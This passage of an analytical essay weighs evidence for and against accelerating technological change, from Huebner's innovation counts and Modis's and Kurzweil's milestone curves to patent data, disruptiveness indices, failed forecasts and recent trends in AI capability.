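|---|---|
| Events per year | Up 42% |
| Events per year, divided by world population | Down 62% |
| Events per year, divided by world income per person | Down 85% |

Huebner considered dividing by population the cautious choice, because income grew faster and would have produced an even steeper decline. But income per person is largely a result of past innovation. If every invention made people richer, dividing by income would make a century of successful innovation look unproductive.

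Dividing by population is a reasonable way to measure how inventive the average person is, but it doesn't show whether technology has a limit. Huebner fitted an unlimited exponential to the level of technology between 1453 and 1873, and it doubles about once a century. If technology had stayed on that exponential, the number of events per year would also have doubled during the twentieth century. Because world population nearly quadrupled, events per person would still have fallen by 47 percent, so most of the decline would have appeared even without a limit.

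The total still grew far too slowly for smooth acceleration. Korotayev's formula for the canonical milestones implies that the milestone rate more than quadrupled between 1900 and 2000, whereas Huebner's events became only 42 percent more frequent. Bunch and Hellemans were presumably somewhat biased towards recent events, since they list 37 separate events involving space shuttle missions. As Huebner points out, removing minor improvements like these would make the recent decline steeper. But historians need time to recognise which recent inventions matter, so the last few decades would look less inventive than they were.

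### The replies from Modis, Smart and Kurzweil

Modis (2005), in *Discussion of Huebner Article*, considered whether innovators are a declining percentage of world population. A falling percentage could lower the world average even if nobody became less inventive. Suppose an industrial region has 400 million people and produces 40 inventions a year per billion people, while the other 1.2 billion people in the world produce 2 per billion. The world average is 11.5 per billion. If the industrial region grows to 1 billion people and the rest of the world to 5 billion, the average falls to 8.3, although the rate in each group is unchanged.

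Huebner anticipated this problem, so he also looked at patents in a single rich country, the United States. Growth in poor countries can't explain a fall in American patents per capita. However, patent counts have other problems.

John Smart, president of the Acceleration Studies Foundation, a think tank, pointed out that Huebner's patent series ended too early. *Creative Accounting* (Bailey, 2005) reports that patents per person fell by half between 1915 and 1985 but had recovered to 75 percent of the peak by 1999. With newer data, Smart put the recovery at 95 percent of the peak. The recovery continued, and in 2019 the Patent Office granted about 167,000 patents for inventions to US residents, or roughly 510 per million people, which is above the 400 where the vertical axis of Huebner's graph stops.

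Part of the earlier decline was a fall in patents granted in the 1970s, which Griliches (1989) attributed almost entirely to fluctuations in the Patent Office, where a fairly fixed number of staff handled all the applications. He compared this to a journal, whose output depends on its pages and referees as well as on how many articles people write. By the same reasoning, a rise in patents need not mean that people have become more inventive. Smart's figures refute the claim that patents per person were in permanent decline, but they are not evidence of acceleration.

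Smart's other argument was that much innovation now happens out of sight. A Model T and a Toyota Prius are both cars but use very different technologies, and a modern car requires a lot of computation in its design, manufacture and supply chain. He thinks machines are doing more and more of the innovating, in steps too small and abstract for people to notice. Adler quotes Huebner's answer that an innovation that historians don't notice "is probably a minor event".

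Smart is right that a list of named inventions misses improvements inside existing products. But the nineteenth century also had many such improvements, for example in steam engines and machine tools. To defend the claim that innovation is accelerating, he would have to show that the share of innovation these lists miss has grown enough to offset the decline in the count. Without a measure of that share, any fall in the count could be explained as a shift toward unlisted improvements.

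Kurzweil dismissed Huebner's source as "an arbitrary list of about 7000 events". That objection applies more strongly to the lists pooled in Kurzweil's own chart, which are much shorter.

### Other reference works

The shape of the curve depends on which book the events are counted from, as well as on the denominator. According to the Adam Smith Institute's *Are we innovating less?*, Huebner's index correlates at 0.865 with figures from Charles Murray's *Human Accomplishment*, compiled for a different purpose. This makes it less likely that Bunch and Hellemans's personal taste produced the whole pattern. But Murray's survey ends in 1950, so it can't confirm the later decline, and both works could omit the same kinds of events.

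A much larger list gives a different picture. Buera, Kornejew and colleagues (2026) compiled it from English Wikipedia for *Innovation and Development over the (Very) Long Run*. They used language models to find articles about technological innovations and to record when and where each one first worked. After removing duplicates and projects that never worked, they had 54,079 innovations, the earliest a hunting weapon from about 5 million years ago. The list ends in 1999 because Wikipedia may not yet fully cover later innovations.

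They found that innovations per person had increased enormously over the very long run, but not everywhere. The trends in the last two centuries depend on the country:

| Country | Innovations per person |
|---|---|
| United States | Steady rise for more than two centuries |
| United Kingdom | Very high during and after the First Industrial Revolution, then stagnant |
| Germany and France | Notable decline after the Second World War |

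The American series shows continuous progress, with no peak in 1916 or any other year. An observer who looked only at Britain, however, might share Huebner's view that the great age of invention was long ago. Over the last three centuries, one or two countries produced half of the world's innovations with less than a tenth of its people, which supports the concern about using world population as the denominator.

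Wikipedia could still exaggerate the rise, because its present-day editors may write articles about minor electronic devices while leaving out equally important farm tools from 1800. Buera and colleagues checked their counts against patent applications and found that countries with many patents per person also had many Wikipedia innovations. But that comparison covers only 1970 to 1999. It shows that Wikipedia ranks countries sensibly, but it can't reveal a bias toward recent inventions that affects all countries alike.

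Kelly, Papanikolaou and colleagues used patent texts to build an index of American innovation from 1840 to 2010, and found waves of technology that help to predict productivity. Depending on the source, innovation per person has declined, risen or come in waves.

Inventions grouped into a few broad phases again follow a hyperbola. *The Cybernetic Revolution and Singularity* divides the history of technology since 40,000 years ago into four systems of production, from hunting and gathering to the present, with six phases in each. The rate at which one phase follows another fits a hyperbola with an R² of 0.99 and a singularity date in the early twenty-second century. In the underlying theory, the six phases keep roughly the same relative lengths in every system. This assumption makes the series more regular and supplies dates for phases that haven't happened yet.

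### New things from old parts

If inventors combine existing things, each invention should make more inventions possible. The biologist Stuart Kauffman called the set of things that are one step away from what already exists the "adjacent possible". A smartphone, for instance, was not in the adjacent possible of 1900, because several of its components didn't exist. Kauffman and others turned this idea into an equation. If M is the number of things that exist at one time step, the number at the next is

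M(next) = (1 − μ)M + a₁C(M, 1) + a₂C(M, 2) + … + a_M C(M, M).

Here μ is the share of things that disappear in each step. C(M, i) is the number of ways to choose i things out of M, and aᵢ is the share of those combinations that lead to something new. Usually aᵢ is smaller for larger combinations, because it is harder to make many parts work together.

The number of combinations grows extremely fast. Four things can form 4 groups of one, 6 pairs, 4 groups of three and 1 group of four, or 15 groups in all. The general number is 2^M − 1, as in the model fitted to the milestones, so each new thing roughly doubles it. If nothing disappears and a fixed share a of all groups succeeds, the equation is approximately

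M(next) = M + a × 2^M.

The continuous version replaces the steps with a smooth flow, dM/dt = a × 2^M. This table starts both versions with four things and sets a to 0.01:

| Time | Continuous version | Step-by-step version |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 5.2 | 5.0 |
| 9 | 13.1 | 7.2 |
| 10 | No value | 8.6 |
| 12 | No value | 69 |
| 13 | No value | About 8 × 10¹⁸ |

In the continuous version, a new thing is available for further combinations the moment it appears. Each addition doubles the speed, so the gaps between additions halve each time, as in the toy series of milestones, and the total becomes infinite shortly after time 9. In the step-by-step version, inventors can't use anything new until the next step. A finite number of things has a finite number of combinations, so the total stays finite at every step, although at time 14 it has more than two quintillion digits, which is absurd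 as a description of any real economy.

The singularity date in the continuous version is therefore a product of the mathematics. As Bellina and colleagues argue, it shouldn't be read as the date when growth must slow down either. The equation leaves out real limits such as scarce resources, so fitting it to past data can't show when those limits will take effect.

Combining technologies doesn't have to produce hyperbolic growth, and US patents are the best example. The Patent Office labels each patent with codes for the technologies it uses, so researchers can treat a patent as a combination of codes. Bellina and colleagues found that the number of patents has grown roughly exponentially since about 1860, but the number of distinct codes grew linearly until 1980.

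In their model, the number of patents P grows in proportion to (1 + α)^C, where C is the number of codes and α is defined as in their milestone model. Each new code therefore adds a constant percentage to the number of patents. If each code adds 0.1 percent and 30 new codes arrive every year, patents grow by about 3 percent a year for as long as codes arrive at that pace. Growth is exponential, with no singularity, because the arrival of new codes doesn't speed up. Earlier models got the same result only by also assuming that older inventions gradually drop out of use in new combinations.

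The fit doesn't prove that combination is the cause. Whenever one quantity grows exponentially and another grows linearly, plotting the logarithm of the first against the second gives a straight line. Patents could have grown exponentially because the number of engineers did.

The linear growth of codes matters more for the theory of acceleration because a new code marks a new kind of technology, which is closer to a new stage than another patent is. Vice's *Fundamental Innovation Peaked in 1870 and That's a Good Thing* describes an earlier study of the same codes by researchers connected with the Santa Fe Institute. They found that the arrival of new technologies increased exponentially from the start of the patent system until it peaked in about 1870. Since then, about 40 percent of new patents have been refinements of older ones. Neither study found that new kinds of technology kept arriving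 faster during the twentieth century. But the codes are administrative categories, so their number also depends on how finely the Patent Office divides a field.

### More researchers for each step

Counting inventions leaves out how much work they took. Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, compared progress with the number of people working on it, using the identity

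growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers.

The best-known case in their study is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. By the 2010s, the industry needed more than 18 times as many researchers to achieve that doubling as in the early 1970s. The study found similar declines in research productivity for crops and medicine. For the US economy as a whole, research productivity fell by a factor of 41 from the 1930s, halving about every 13 years.

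This is a problem for Kurzweil's argument that progress accelerates because each stage provides better tools for the next. Chip designers in 2010 had far better computers than those in 1970, but each designer contributed less to the doubling rate. Kurzweil's other feedback, in which cheaper computing attracts more investment, fits the evidence better, but it makes progress depend on a growing number of researchers, which would be harder to sustain with a shrinking population. The Center for Global Development's *Ultimate Resource Peaking* predicts that growth in living standards will eventually slow, both because each researcher contributes less and because the population will shrink.

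The size of the decline depends on what counts as a unit of progress. Bloom and colleagues treat going from two thousand transistors on a chip to four thousand as the same achievement as going from one billion to two billion. If density doubles every two years for forty years, it rises about a millionfold. With 18 times as many researchers, each one then adds more than 50,000 times as many transistors as before. Economists have a good reason to use percentages, because in simple growth models a fixed number of researchers can keep technology growing at a fixed percentage rate. The study is strong evidence against that assumption, but it doesn't show that researchers are making fewer discoveries.

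In *Growth Is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2025) followed patenting by American firms over 46 years. They found that patents per researcher had increased, with little sign of a general decline in high-quality patents. The link between patents and firms' growth had stayed fairly stable, but growth unrelated to patents had weakened. If they are right, slow growth is poor evidence that inventors are running out of ideas. But they measure ideas by patents, and firms may simply be patenting more of what they do.

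If individual research has become harder, one reason may be that there is more to learn. In *The Burden of Knowledge and the 'Death of the Renaissance Man'*, Jones (2005) argues that each generation of innovators has to master more knowledge before adding to it. Innovators can respond by studying for longer, specialising more narrowly and working in bigger teams. Huebner had similarly suggested, as an alternative to his economic limit, that people are approaching the limits of the human brain. He thought that better ways of filtering information, or artificial intelligence, might reverse the decline.

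This explanation reverses part of Kurzweil's theory. Stored information preserves what earlier inventors learned, but later inventors still have to absorb it. Better storage speeds up innovation only if it saves more effort than the extra learning requires.

### Do new discoveries replace old ones?

In *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time*, Park, Leahey and Funk (2023) tried to measure how much each discovery changes its field, using 45 million scientific papers and 3.9 million patents. They reasoned that after a disruptive discovery, people cite the new work and stop citing the work it built on, but that people cite both if the new work only adds to what came before.

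Their score looks at the citations made within five years of publication:

disruptiveness = (F − B)/(F + B + R).

F is the number of later works that cite the paper but none of its references, B is the number that cite both the paper and at least one of its references, and R is the number that cite only the references. Scores range from −1 to 1. For example, if six later works cite only the paper, two cite both and two cite only its references, the score is (6 − 2)/10 = 0.4.

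The average score fell steeply in every broad field. An average can fall because ordinary papers multiply, even if the number of breakthroughs stays the same. Skeptic's *The Waning of Scientific Innovation* therefore misreads the score when it presents the result as a claim that innovation has dropped by at least 90 percent. Park and colleagues found that the number of highly disruptive works had stayed roughly constant, which would contradict both smooth acceleration and a collapse of innovation.

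*Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (Holst, Algaba and colleagues, 2024) attributes much of the decline to missing data. If a database lists no references for a paper, it cannot show later papers citing those references, so B and R are both zero. A single later citation then gives the paper the maximum score of 1. Such records are more common among older works, often because the database failed to capture the reference list.

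A small proportion of these records can greatly change the average. Suppose the true average score is always 0.05, but 20 percent of papers in an early year have no recorded references and so score 1. The average for that year is 0.24. If the proportion later falls to 2 percent, the average falls to about 0.07, a drop of more than two thirds even though the true average has not changed. The same error affects the number of highly disruptive works. If many of the early ones are papers with missing references, the true number may have risen.

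Reference lists have also become longer. A longer list gives later authors more chances to cite something on it, which raises B and R and lowers the score. Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2024) made this criticism in *The disruption index is biased by citation inflation*.

Park and colleagues replied in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (2025). They used the dataset, measure and exclusions that Holst and colleagues preferred, and still found a statistically significant decline in the disruptiveness of both papers and patents. They also argued that their critics' dataset contained nearly three times as many papers without references as the original. The missing records therefore probably exaggerate the decline but do not explain all of it. The remaining decline is an average across a fast-growing literature, so it is weak evidence about how often major discoveries occur.

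### Faster chips and slower progress elsewhere

In response to Huebner, Eric Drexler, an early theorist of nanotechnology, recommended the simpler approach of measuring what machines can do. He suggested the speed of transport, the capacity of data channels and the cost of computation, none of which depends on a historian's choice of inventions. Adler quotes Drexler's summary of the evidence: "Some have followed exponential trends, some have not."

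Critics accuse Kurzweil of graphing mostly technologies that improved enormously, such as computing, the internet and DNA sequencing. Airliners, by contrast, fly no faster today than the jets of the 1960s. American Affairs' *Technological Stagnation Is a Choice* describes a growing group of scientists, scholars and investors who believe that the growth of digital technology has misled people about progress in other fields. Kavanagh, Lightfoot and Lilley (2021) looked at a range of American indicators in *Are we living in a time of particularly rapid social change?* and concluded that change is not especially rapid now compared with the first half of the twentieth century.

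Kurzweil can reply that his law now concerns information technologies, so aeroplanes don't count against it. The narrower law is easier to defend, but it no longer covers the whole history of life and technology, as the milestone chart was meant to. It also leaves unclear which technologies qualify. If a field counts as an information technology only once it starts to improve exponentially, no slowly improving technology could be a counterexample.

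Even in computing, a long exponential may turn out to be the early part of a logistic curve. Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, calculates that an exponential is only 15 percent above the matching logistic when growth has reached 13 percent of its ceiling. He also notes that the stated doubling time of Moore's law lengthened from one year in 1965 to two years in 1975.

Technology can also improve at a steady exponential rate without new stages arriving ever faster. Engineers can keep doubling the density of chips for decades within one of Kurzweil's paradigms. In the Wikipedia dataset, the integrated circuit dates from 1958, 11 years after the transistor. It is still the basis of computing 68 years later, unless stacked, three-dimensional chips count as the sixth paradigm that Kurzweil expected. Computers have become vastly more powerful in that time, even though the interval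 between paradigms has grown longer.

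## Forecasts checked against what happened

Everyone who fitted a curve to a list of milestones already knew when the milestones had happened. Forecasters don't have that advantage, and several forecasts of accelerating history are now old enough to check. The oldest was made more than a century ago.

### Henry Adams and the square root of time

Adams (1909), in *The Rule of Phase Applied to History*, compared the history of thought to a substance that passes from ice to water to steam. He held that a Religious Phase of many thousands of years ended around 1600, when Galileo, Bacon and Descartes began a Mechanical Phase. An Electric Phase would come next, followed by an Ethereal Phase, named after the ether that physicists of the time believed carried light. Adams assumed that the average speed of thought in each phase is the square of the speed in the phase before, as in the series 6, 36,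 1,296. He applied the inverse rule to time, so each phase lasts the square root of the number of years in the one before.

The forecast depends on when the Mechanical Phase ended. Adams tried 1900, and then allowed it another hundred years:

| Phase | Mechanical Phase ends in 1900 | Mechanical Phase ends in 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Religious | 300² = 90,000 years | 400² = 160,000 years |
| Mechanical | 300 years | 400 years |
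| Electric | √300, about 17 years, to 1917 | √400 = 20 years, to 2020 |
| Ethereal | About 4 years, to 1921 | √20, about 4.5 years, to about 2025 |

Adams printed only the final date of the second version, but his arithmetic is right. He wrote that the Ethereal Phase would bring thought "to the limit of its possibilities". Both dates have passed without thought reaching any such limit. But a failure of the forecast is hard to recognise, because he thought the end might bring either a standstill of indefinite length or a change as surprising as water turning into vapour.

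The 2025 date, which looks impressive because it is so close to the dates of Korotayev's hyperbolas, requires the Electric Phase to begin in 2000. Adams himself suggested that the dynamo had turned society toward electrical thinking around 1870. If the Mechanical Phase ended then, his rule gives a final date of 1890, almost two decades before he wrote.

The rule also gives different answers in different units. Three hundred years is 3,600 months, and the square root of that is 60 months, or five years. The Ethereal Phase then lasts less than eight months and ends in 1905. If we count in decades, the last two phases take about 55 and 23 years, and the end comes in 1978. No real law of history could depend on a choice between months and decades. The series also doesn't converge on a date. Repeated square roots of a number of years approach one year and never fall below it, so after 1921 the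 phases could go on forever, at about one a year.

### Dates that came and went

The Russian researcher Sergey Grinchenko dated the singularity to 1981. Panov dated it to 2004, give or take 15 years, a range that ended in 2019. Von Foerster's doomsday date passed in November 2026.

The intervals between revolutions test these forecasts better than the date of the limit does, because hardly anyone who fits these curves expects change to become infinite. By Panov's rule, each revolution comes 2.67 times closer to the limit than the last. His final entry is the collapse of the Communist bloc in 1991. If the limit was about 2004, the next two revolutions should have come in about 1999 and 2002, but the list he published in 2005 has nothing after 1991. If the limit was 2019, they should have come in about 2008 and 2015.

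Starting from the internet in 1995, Korotayev's formula for the canonical milestones predicts four more by the end of 2026, the last two about two years apart. He would not treat their absence as a failure, since he thinks the slowdown began decades ago. But if he expects the formula to stop working before its last few predictions, we can test it only against past milestones.

One forecast, from Hawkins's 1983 series, looks better. It placed the next great change of world view in 2021, and ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, a close match after almost four decades. However, a reader could claim an equally close match with the 2020 pandemic.

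### Two forecasts from the same milestones

Modis's 2002 paper offers a better test, because it made two rival forecasts from the same milestones and gave dates for both.

| Milestone after the internet | Exponential forecast | Logistic forecast |
|---|---|---|
| First | After 13.4 years, in 2008 | After 38 years, in 2033 |
| Second | 6.3 years later, in 2015 | 45 years later, in 2078 |
| Third | 3.0 years later, in 2018 | 69 years later, in 2147 |
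| Fourth | 1.4 years later, in 2019 | 124 years later, in 2271 |

These dates count from 1995, when the last canonical milestone happened. In 2002 Modis counted from 2000 instead, which put the first logistic milestone in 2038 and the last exponential one no later than 2026. His later papers count from 1995, as his definition of an interval requires, so the last exponential milestone was due by the early 2020s, and both deadlines for it have now passed.

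In 2012 Modis saw no obvious candidate for the first milestone that the exponential trend predicted. By 2020, he reported, none of the milestones expected in 2008, 2015 and 2018 had come. In his paper on entropy, he raised the number of missing milestones to five. He granted that there had been many small ones, but none on the scale of the internet, DNA or nuclear energy.

The later part of the exponential forecast clearly failed. It predicted that world-changing milestones would arrive every six days by 2022, and nobody could have overlooked developments as important as the internet arriving that often. The first miss is less certain, because it depends on the judgment of Modis, who already favoured the other curve. He recalls a woman telling him that he should have included Facebook, which she thought was just as important as the internet, but he left it out because he wondered whether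 Thomas Edison would have agreed.

Social media has since joined the list of milestones. *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity* (Modis, 2026) groups it with artificial intelligence and big data in the latest entry, dated 2023. Facebook reached 100 million users in 2008. If social media had its own entry for that year, the exponential's first forecast would have been exactly right. The result of the test therefore depends partly on which events share an entry, as the shape of the original list did.

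### AI as the missing milestone

In 2020, Modis suggested that the next milestone, which the logistic curve placed around 2033, might be a cluster of achievements in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Complexity*, Modis (2023) counted AI alone as the new milestone and dated it to 2023, 28 years after the internet. That is ten years earlier than the logistic curve predicted and almost fifteen years later than the exponential curve predicted.

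The logistic came closer, but only because of how Modis dates AI. His 2025 paper dates a milestone to when society began to feel its effects, not to its discovery. A historian of computing might prefer 2012, when a neural network won a leading image-recognition contest by a wide margin. With that date, the exponential's first forecast would have been closer.

In two other cases, Modis's logistic curves also put the ceiling on growth far too low, though a ceiling may well exist. In 2012 Modis wrote that internet use had already reached its ceiling in the United States, at 72 percent of the population, and would not rise much above 67 percent in the European Union. More than nine in ten people now use it in both places. He also expected the number of transistors on a microprocessor to grow by less than a factor of eight before levelling off. His newest example, Intel's Poulson, has 3.1 billion,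 while Apple's M1 Max, a laptop processor from 2021, has 57 billion, about 18 times as many.

### Are the intervals still shrinking?

The 2026 table gives dates in years before 2000, and subtracting neighbouring dates gives the intervals. The last column shows how many times shorter each interval is than the one before it.

| Interval | Length, years | Shrinkage |
|---|---|---|
| Renaissance to Industrial Revolution | 287 | 3.2 |
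| Industrial Revolution to modern physics | 103 | 2.8 |
| Modern physics to nuclear energy, DNA and the transistor | 46 | 2.2 |
| Nuclear energy, DNA and the transistor to the internet | 46 | 1.0 |
| Internet to AI | 28 | 1.6 |

Modis is right that this compression has slowed recently. Over the whole table, which begins with the domestication of fire, each interval is on average 2.2 times shorter than the one before. Over the last two steps the average is 1.3, the lowest for any two consecutive steps. The milestone rate is still higher than ever, because the last interval is the shortest in the table.

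That is some evidence of a slowdown, but it is sensitive to small changes in the dates. The table puts modern physics 97 years before 2000. In 2025, when Modis used all 128 of his entries instead of only those that appeared at least twice, the same milestone fell 104 years before 2000. With that date, the last four intervals become 96, 53, 46 and 28 years. The standstill disappears, although the intervals still shrink more slowly than average. Giving social media its own entry, dated 2008, has a larger effect because it splits the 28-year interval into intervals of 13 and 15 years.

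Modis expects the next milestone between 2050 and 2052, 27 to 29 years after AI. If the intervals between milestones went back to shrinking by a factor of 2.2, it would come around 2036. A milestone as important as AI in the 2030s would therefore count against his forecast. A fair test would require agreeing now on what qualifies as a milestone and who decides, because his list has already changed once to admit a candidate.

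He also forecasts how much complexity AI will add, but this can't yet be measured because his rule depends on the interval between a milestone and the next one, and the interval after AI hasn't ended. In the units of his 2025 paper, the added complexity is one divided by that interval, so the internet scores 1/28, or 0.036. The fitted curve gives AI 0.035 or 0.036, depending on the set of milestones, but this only restates the forecast that the next milestone is 27 to 29 years away.

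The rule produces strange results. If AI had arrived in 2033, the internet would have scored 1/38. Because AI came earlier, the internet's score is more than a third higher, although nothing about the internet changed. If another milestone comes in 2030, AI will score four times as high as the internet. If AI dominates the world for a century and nothing comparable follows until 2123, it will score about a quarter as high. In 2023 Modis expected AI to add somewhat less complexity than the internet, but by 2025 he expected it to add slightly more. A better understanding of AI could not have settled which would add more, because under this rule the answer depends entirely on when the next milestone comes.

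### Extending Kurzweil's line

Kurzweil's chart of milestones ends with the personal computer, about thirty years before he published it. In *The Singularity*, published in Washington Monthly, Kevin Drum complained that the chart cheated by stopping so early. He extended the line to the month before he wrote, which implied a major invention every week. Drum still accepted Kurzweil's main argument about computing power and thought that intelligent machines were coming.

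The figure of a week depends on where Drum stopped. On a line like this one, the interval between milestones is very roughly half the time left before the present, so milestones come every couple of weeks or so at one month before the present and every few hours at one day before.

Kurzweil replied that the chart shows only a past trend. He argued that nobody can validly extend a log-log plot, because its time axis can't continue into the future. To extrapolate, he said, we should put time on a linear axis, as he had done in another chart showing how long people took to adopt inventions from the telephone to the mobile phone.

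He is right that the axis can't reach the future, but Drum extended the line only over thirty years that had already passed, and it did not match what happened in them. There is also no general rule against extending such a line. A straight line on a log-log plot represents a definite formula, as it does on a semi-log plot, and extending either line fails if the formula stops holding.

Kurzweil could have given a better answer by moving the singularity date. If the intervals converge on 2045 instead of the present, then in 2005, with 40 years left, milestones should have been about 20 years apart, which is believable. But the formula would then be a hyperbola that becomes infinite in 2045, and Kurzweil says that growth will remain finite.

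### Is the singularity always near?

The writer Kevin Kelly took Drum's objection further in The Technium's *The Singularity Is Always Near*. He argued that a chart like Kurzweil's puts the singularity at the present whenever someone draws it. If Benjamin Franklin had plotted the same graph in 1800, he would have concluded that the singularity was happening in 1800. (Franklin died in 1790, but the argument doesn't need him.)

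Kelly is right that no date is special under exponential growth. If the rate of milestones has always doubled every century, half of all milestones up to any date fall in the hundred years before it. People in 1500, 1800 and 2000 would all see milestones concentrated near their own time, and all would have equal reason to predict that something extraordinary was about to happen.

Kelly wrongly treats the straight line as a sign of exponential growth, which would curve on the chart's axes. If the line instead represents a hyperbola like Korotayev's, someone in 1800 should have found recent milestones about 110 years apart, with no sign that they were converging on 1800. Only lists made in Franklin's time could show which pattern an observer would have seen then.

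Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, agreed that an exponential looks the same everywhere, but argued that the level a curve has reached still matters. When the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, grew from 10,000 to 80,000 nodes, only a few thousand scientists cared, whereas growth from 10 million to 80 million changed the world, though it looks identical on a logarithmic plot. He also explained that his singularity metaphor comes from the event horizon of a black hole, which is hard to see past.

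This is a good answer to Kelly, but it makes the long chart unnecessary. Kurzweil needs evidence from outside the curve to say which level will matter. He estimates that simulating a human brain would take 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ calculations per second, then uses trends in computing to work out when machines will reach that speed. The calculation doesn't use the dates of the first mammals or the invention of the wheel.

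If we accept Kurzweil's reply to Drum, the chart is evidence only that the listed events came closer together in the past. That supports the modest claim, subject to the doubts about how people chose the events, but not the prediction for 2045. Kurzweil also says, in the same response to Kelly, that his charts show technological evolution emerging smoothly from biological evolution. This claim relies on the line keeping its shape where biology meets technology, so he can't dismiss that shape when it fails to fit the latest thirty years.

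The chart of adoption times is easier to defend, and AI chatbots have since spread faster than the Web did, consistent with its trend. But the chart covers little more than a century of communication technology, and it shows how quickly people adopted inventions, not how often new ones appeared.

### Fast progress in one technology

AI now provides better evidence of acceleration than any list of milestones. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In March 2025 the horizon was about an hour, and METR estimated that it had been doubling about every seven months for six years. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (METR, November 2026) puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months. Public models now have time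 horizons of up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks.

A shorter doubling time means the percentage growth rate has risen, so by this measure progress has been faster than exponential. Most of the tasks involve software, but the result doesn't depend on anyone's opinion about which events changed the world. At the current pace, the horizon grows about tenfold a year. If that continued for three years, 27 hours would become 27,000 hours, or more than 13 years of full-time work.

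None of this confirms a law about how often new stages arrive. AI is one entry in Modis's table, and it would still be one entry if the horizon doubled every 3.6 years. A technology can improve enormously within a single stage, as computer chips did. The recent speed-up could be the latest part of one smooth curve, the start of a new growth mode of the kind Hanson describes, or the steep part of a logistic curve. A few years of data from one technology aren't enough to distinguish these possibilities, or to show whether the same curve ran through the Cambrian.

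AI's capabilities may also advance well ahead of their effects. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that how soon the effects follow will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. They also see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended work. METR's 27-hour figure comes from tasks with checkable answers, although METR also finds improvement on tasks that are hard to score.

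Their argument matters for milestone forecasts if, as in Modis's dating, a milestone counts from the time society feels its effects. Slow institutions can then delay a milestone however good the technology is, so AI's time horizon could double every few months without milestones coming any closer together.

Rapid progress in AI could still support the mechanism Kurzweil proposes for the future, in which machines take over designing better machines. Kapoor and colleagues take seriously the prospect that AI will automate AI research, without assuming that this ends in superintelligence. Researchers can test the mechanism by measuring how much faster AI research goes with AI's help than without it. The result would not depend on how the first cells, the first mammals and the first stone tools were spaced in time.
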